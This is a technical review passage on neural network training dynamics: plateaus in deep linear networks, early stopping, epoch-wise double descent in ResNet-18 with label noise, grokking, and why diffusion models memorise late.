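A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step. It can represent only the weighted sums that linear regression can, but it learns them differently because the layers multiply each other.

Advani and Saxe analyse such a network with a single output and small random starting weights. They show that one number z for each input direction and one number u shared by all directions are enough to describe training. A network with 100 inputs and three layers may have about 20,000 weights, and 101 numbers then replace them. The student's value along a direction is u × z. With two layers of weights, z changes at the speed

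u × λ × (least-squares answer − u × z)

This is the rule for plain regression multiplied by u. Both u and z start small, so learning begins with a plateau. For example, suppose a direction has λ = 1 and a least-squares answer of 1, and u and z start at equal values. The student's value u × z then reaches one half at t = 2.3 if it starts at 0.01, and at t = 4.6 if it starts at 0.0001. Plain regression from zero reaches one half at t = 0.69.

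The rest of the linear account roughly carries over. Directions with small eigenvalues are still learned last, so early stopping should still help. Along a frozen direction z never changes, so large starting weights still do lasting harm when data are scarce. The harm can even grow, because u increases during training and multiplies z's initial value. Advani and Saxe point out the resulting tradeoff between small starting weights, which slow the beginning of training, and large ones, which leave a permanent error.

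The reduction is exact only if the hidden units start perfectly arranged, though simulations with small random weights at several depths followed it closely. It also covers only networks with one output, and Advani and Saxe warn that networks with several outputs can learn in separate stages, which plain regression cannot do.

Olmin and Lindsten take up the case of several outputs for networks with two layers of weights. They choose starting weights that let each direction evolve on its own, and they describe it by two properties of the data. One is the eigenvalue λ. The other, σ, measures how strongly the inputs along the direction vary together with the answers. The student's value z then changes at the speed

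√(γ² + 4η²z²) × (σ − λz)

where γ (which here has nothing to do with ridge regression) is the imbalance between the two layers at the start and η is the geometric mean of their step sizes. If the first layer doesn't train, η is zero and the equation describes plain regression, where λ sets the pace. If the layers start in balance, γ is zero and σ sets the pace of convergence instead.

In a two-layer network, test error can fall a second time because some directions predict the answers better than others, even if the inputs vary equally in every direction. The initial plateau also makes possible the extra route mentioned earlier, in which the fast direction reaches its best point before the slow one has properly started.

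Their formulas show how much easier this makes a second fall. In one of their simulated settings, with balanced layers, equal eigenvalues and starting values of 0.01, a second fall becomes possible when σ is about 1.8 times as large along the fast direction as along the slow one. In plain regression with the same overshoots, the eigenvalues have to differ by a factor of 6.2. In the simulations, raising σ along one direction produced a second fall only when both layers learned.

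This is a necessary condition, derived for special starting weights and plenty of data. The network can learn along at most as many directions as it has outputs, so a one-output network like Advani and Saxe's would have a single error curve in this analysis and no second fall.

### Small nonlinear networks of many sizes

Advani and Saxe used simulations to test whether their conclusions hold for nonlinear networks. The teacher was a random network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. It labelled 300 examples with an SNR of 1. The students had the same design but between 1 and 16,326 hidden units, and they averaged each result over 50 runs.

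In the first set of runs, training changed only the students' output weights and left the first layer at its random starting values. Such a student is linear in its trained weights, so the linear account should apply. It did, and overtraining was worst at about 300 hidden units, equal to the number of examples. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, the small eigenvalues of the hidden layer roughly followed a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur law, with a gap above zero for 500 and 2,000 hidden units but not for 1,000. There was also a separate cluster of 100 larger eigenvalues, one for each input.

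When both layers learned, each hidden unit had 16 trainable weights, so the number of weights matched the number of examples at about 19 hidden units, and overtraining peaked near that size. The linear formula fails in one respect here, because the error at the peak levelled off instead of growing without limit.

The best size for the student depended on when training stopped:

| | Best size, stopped at the best time | Best size, trained to the end |
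|---|---|---|
| Only output weights learn | 16,326 hidden units | about 60 |
| Both layers learn | 34,430 hidden units | about 5 |

In isotropic linear regression, the lowest error during training rises as α falls, so that model does not predict that a very large student is best. But its teacher grows with the student, so a larger student has more to learn from the same data. Here the teacher always has 30 hidden units, and extra units only give the student more ways to match it.

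The noise level affected the results in the direction the linear formula predicts. With an SNR of 10, the largest students needed no early stopping. With an SNR of 0.01, every student with more than 300 hidden units could fit the answers perfectly, but none predicted well even when stopped at the best time.

The linear formula also explains why networks memorise noise readily. The time an overparameterised student takes to reach a given small training error grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance. At α = 0.5, the training error falls to about a thousandth of the teacher's weight variance by t ≈ 33 at an SNR of 5 and by t ≈ 67 at an SNR of 0.01, so 500 times as much noise only about doubles the time. Advani and Saxe connect this to experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in which networks took only slightly longer to fit scrambled labels than real ones.

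Their test on real data is weaker. They trained networks to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, using 1,024 MNIST images of 784 pixels each. Larger networks again did better, and overtraining again looked worst when there were as many weights as examples, but the peaks were faint. Advani and Saxe attribute this to shorter training, 5,000 epochs instead of 75,000 or more. The range of network sizes is also a problem. With a fixed first layer, the largest network had 1,740 hidden units, less than twice the number at the expected peak. With both layers training, a network with two hidden units already has 1,570 weights, so nearly every network tested was past the threshold.

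### Why does ResNet-18 recover?

Most of the argument about the second fall concerns ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with some of the training images labelled wrongly. CIFAR-10 is a standard set with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. When Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained a large enough network this way, its test error fell, rose to a peak at about the time the training error approached zero, and then fell again.

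They explained this through effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Larger networks and longer training both raise this number. They hypothesised that test error peaks when the number is close to P, and that once it is far above P, anything that raises it further lowers the test error. If so, the peak against model size and the peak against training time are the same phenomenon.

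Nakkiran and colleagues' claim, read literally, fails for isotropic linear regression. With ten times as many weights as examples, a student that trains long enough could fit nearly ten times as many examples as it has, but its test error reaches a single minimum, then rises and stays up. Their claim was about neural networks, so this doesn't refute it, but it does show that growing complexity isn't enough to make test error fall a second time.

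Heckel and Yilmaz attributed the second fall in test error to layers that learn at different speeds, and tested this by changing the speeds. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. At the start of training, the directions with the largest eigenvalues belonged mostly to the last layer, so that layer should learn fastest. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order.) Using a smaller step size for the last layer removed the second fall and lowered the best test error reached during training. In ResNet-18, using a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the second fall.

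These interventions are stronger evidence than a matching curve. They show that the bump depends on the relative step sizes, but they don't establish that the error is a sum of two U-shaped curves, because nobody has a formula for the test error of these networks and changing the step sizes also changes the final network. Heckel and Yilmaz also found that variance in the convolutional network rose throughout training, whereas it typically rises and then falls as model size increases. This counts against a single cause for both kinds of double descent.

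Stephenson and Lee asked how much noise a second fall needs. They trained ResNet-18 at widths from 4 to 92 (the standard network has width 64) with up to 10% label noise, and averaged over 10 runs for each combination. Their results were as follows:

- Without added noise, test error fell steadily at every width.
- At widths 4 and 32, they saw little or no second fall at any noise level.
- At widths 64 and 92, a small bump appeared at 2.5% noise, about as large as the random jitter between steps, and grew clear above that.
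- At moderate noise, up to 5% for width 64 and 7.5% for width 92, the end of training gave the lowest error. At 10%, the first low point did.

Stephenson and Lee's linear model, with noise only in the quickly learned directions, has the same sequence: no second fall, then one that goes below the first low point, then one that doesn't. The thresholds cannot be compared, because the networks' is a share of wrong labels and the linear model's is a ratio of variances. One of the linear model's predictions failed. Networks far above the critical size should lose the second fall, but Stephenson and Lee never reached a width where that happened.

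They argue that effective complexity implies a second fall in test error at every noise level, which their threshold contradicts. I would not give this contradiction much weight, because a bump smaller than the jitter would have been invisible.

Two further experiments bear on the cause. In the first, Stephenson and Lee kept only the 100 strongest principal components of the training images, which hold 90% of the variance. ResNet-18 could still fit the noisy training set, but the second fall disappeared and the test error got worse. The linear account predicts this if the weak components carry slowly learned signal. However, the test images kept all their components, so the network was also tested on a kind of image it had never trained on.

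In the second, they stopped ordinary training at many different epochs and replaced the last layer's weights with approximately the values that training this layer alone would eventually produce. With label noise between 0 and 40%, the bump disappeared, and with any noise the error was lower than after ordinary training. They call this a counterexample to effective complexity, because the procedure goes from fitting few examples to fitting all of them without a peak. The linear theory suggests why the replacement is safe. The last layer has 512 inputs and 50,000 examples, so α is about 100, and least squares on fixed features would barely overfit.

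Heckel and Yilmaz slowed the later layers of ResNet-18, while Stephenson and Lee set its last layer directly to its end-of-training state. These changes are nearly opposite, but both removed the bump in test error. Both results fit the idea that the relative timing of the layers matters, but the two explanations differ on which layers learn late, and neither experiment shows which is right.

Pezeshki and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with their formula for strong and weak features. They trained the network for 1,000 epochs at 15% label noise, with many strengths of weight decay, and averaged over 50 runs. Test error followed a single U-shaped curve with medium weight decay and fell a second time with weak decay, as in the linear formula when the feature scales differ by a factor of 100.

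The network's curve and the formula's curve match in shape, but the first shows the share of misclassified images and the second shows squared error. Pezeshki and colleagues call the agreement qualitative. It also doesn't distinguish between the rival explanations. Weight decay lowers the number of examples a network can fit, so the effective complexity explanation, too, predicts that enough decay will remove the second fall in error.

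### What changes inside the network

Test error alone has not settled the dispute. Two studies from 2026 look at the parts of the network separately. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained fully connected networks with three, five and seven layers (roughly 4, 9 and 14 million weights) on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. They tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately.

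The seven-layer network fitted only the correctly labelled images during the first 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong labels as well, and its test loss rose. From about epoch 7,000 the test loss fell again, while the network kept fitting the wrong labels. The five-layer network's test loss stagnated and the three-layer network's rose, and neither fell again within a million epochs.

The early part fits the linear account if the true classes lie along strong directions and the wrong labels are spread over many weak ones. A linear student learns signal and noise equally fast along any single direction, so a network that learns clean images first must have signal and noise in different directions. The recovery in test error resembles benign overfitting.

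All three networks fitted the noisy training set about equally well by the end, so fitting the noise is not enough for recovery. Kubo and colleagues also found that, in the deeper layers, wrongly labelled images came to produce different activity from correctly labelled images of the same class. They suggest that a small part of the network then handles the real pattern while the rest stores the exceptions. But the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well as the seven-layer one and didn't recover. The researchers also link the recovery to a single hidden unit whose activity became very large at about epoch 7,000. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody removed the unit to test whether the recovery depends on it.

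In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split a network into its last layer, the readout, and the earlier layers, which produce the representation. At many points in training, they fitted a new regularised linear classifier to the current representation. If this classifier does better than the network, the problem is in the readout, but if its accuracy falls as training continues, the representation has deteriorated.

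In a network trained with label noise, the fresh classifier did better on correct labels than the network's own readout. This supports Stephenson and Lee's finding that a better last layer is available throughout training. But while test accuracy was getting worse, the fresh classifier stopped improving and the classes became harder to separate in the representation. Linear regression has no counterpart to this, since its inputs never change. The bump and both of these changes disappeared without label noise, and Chou and colleagues conclude that the second fall here comes from an unusual training recipe. Their account of the recovery is less convincing. They find that the wrong labels increasingly drive the readout's updates during that phase, but this doesn't explain why accuracy on new images improves.

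They apply the same test to grokking, in which a network fits its training set quickly but predicts well on new data only much later. One published example used 1,000 MNIST images and starting weights more than four times their usual size. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared.

The linear model can produce this kind of delay. With α = 0.5, starting weights four times as large as the teacher's and a weight decay of 0.001, the student has fitted its training set by about t = 50, but the starting weights in the frozen directions shrink only as exp(−0.001t). These directions contribute 7.7 to the test error at t = 50, 1.6 at t = 1,000 and 0.65 at t = 2,000. In other cases of grokking, on tasks such as modular addition, Chou and colleagues found that the representation improved gradually from early in training, well before test accuracy rose.

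### A window that widens with the data

Early stopping is easy when a network learns useful features long before it overfits. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) derives this separation for nonlinear networks in which both layers learn, with many hidden units and many examples per input variable. It uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the individual weights with equations for their typical behaviour.

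The two-layer network follows the same order as linear regression, but the late stage differs. In linear regression, the average student never loses what it has learned about the teacher, and test error rises only because noise accumulates. In the two-layer network, late training can also undo useful features.

*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds a similar separation in image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and then creates new ones by starting from pure noise. If it minimised its training loss perfectly, it could only reproduce its training images. In the experiments, the training time at which a model starts to produce good images hardly depends on the number of training images, while the time at which it starts to copy its training images grows in proportion to their number. A calculation with a random feature model gives the same two time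 scales.

The benign-overfitting example from linear regression shows where this proportionality can come from. It had strong directions with variance 1 and a million weak ones, and the weak part of each example had a squared length of about 100. Practitioners usually average the training loss over the examples rather than sum it, which divides every learning speed by the number of examples, P. The strong eigenvalues are about P, so the student learns the signal at a speed of about 1 whatever the size of the training set. It fits the noise in individual examples at a speed of about 100/P, which is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. With ten times as much data, there is therefore ten times as long to stop before the student fits the noise.
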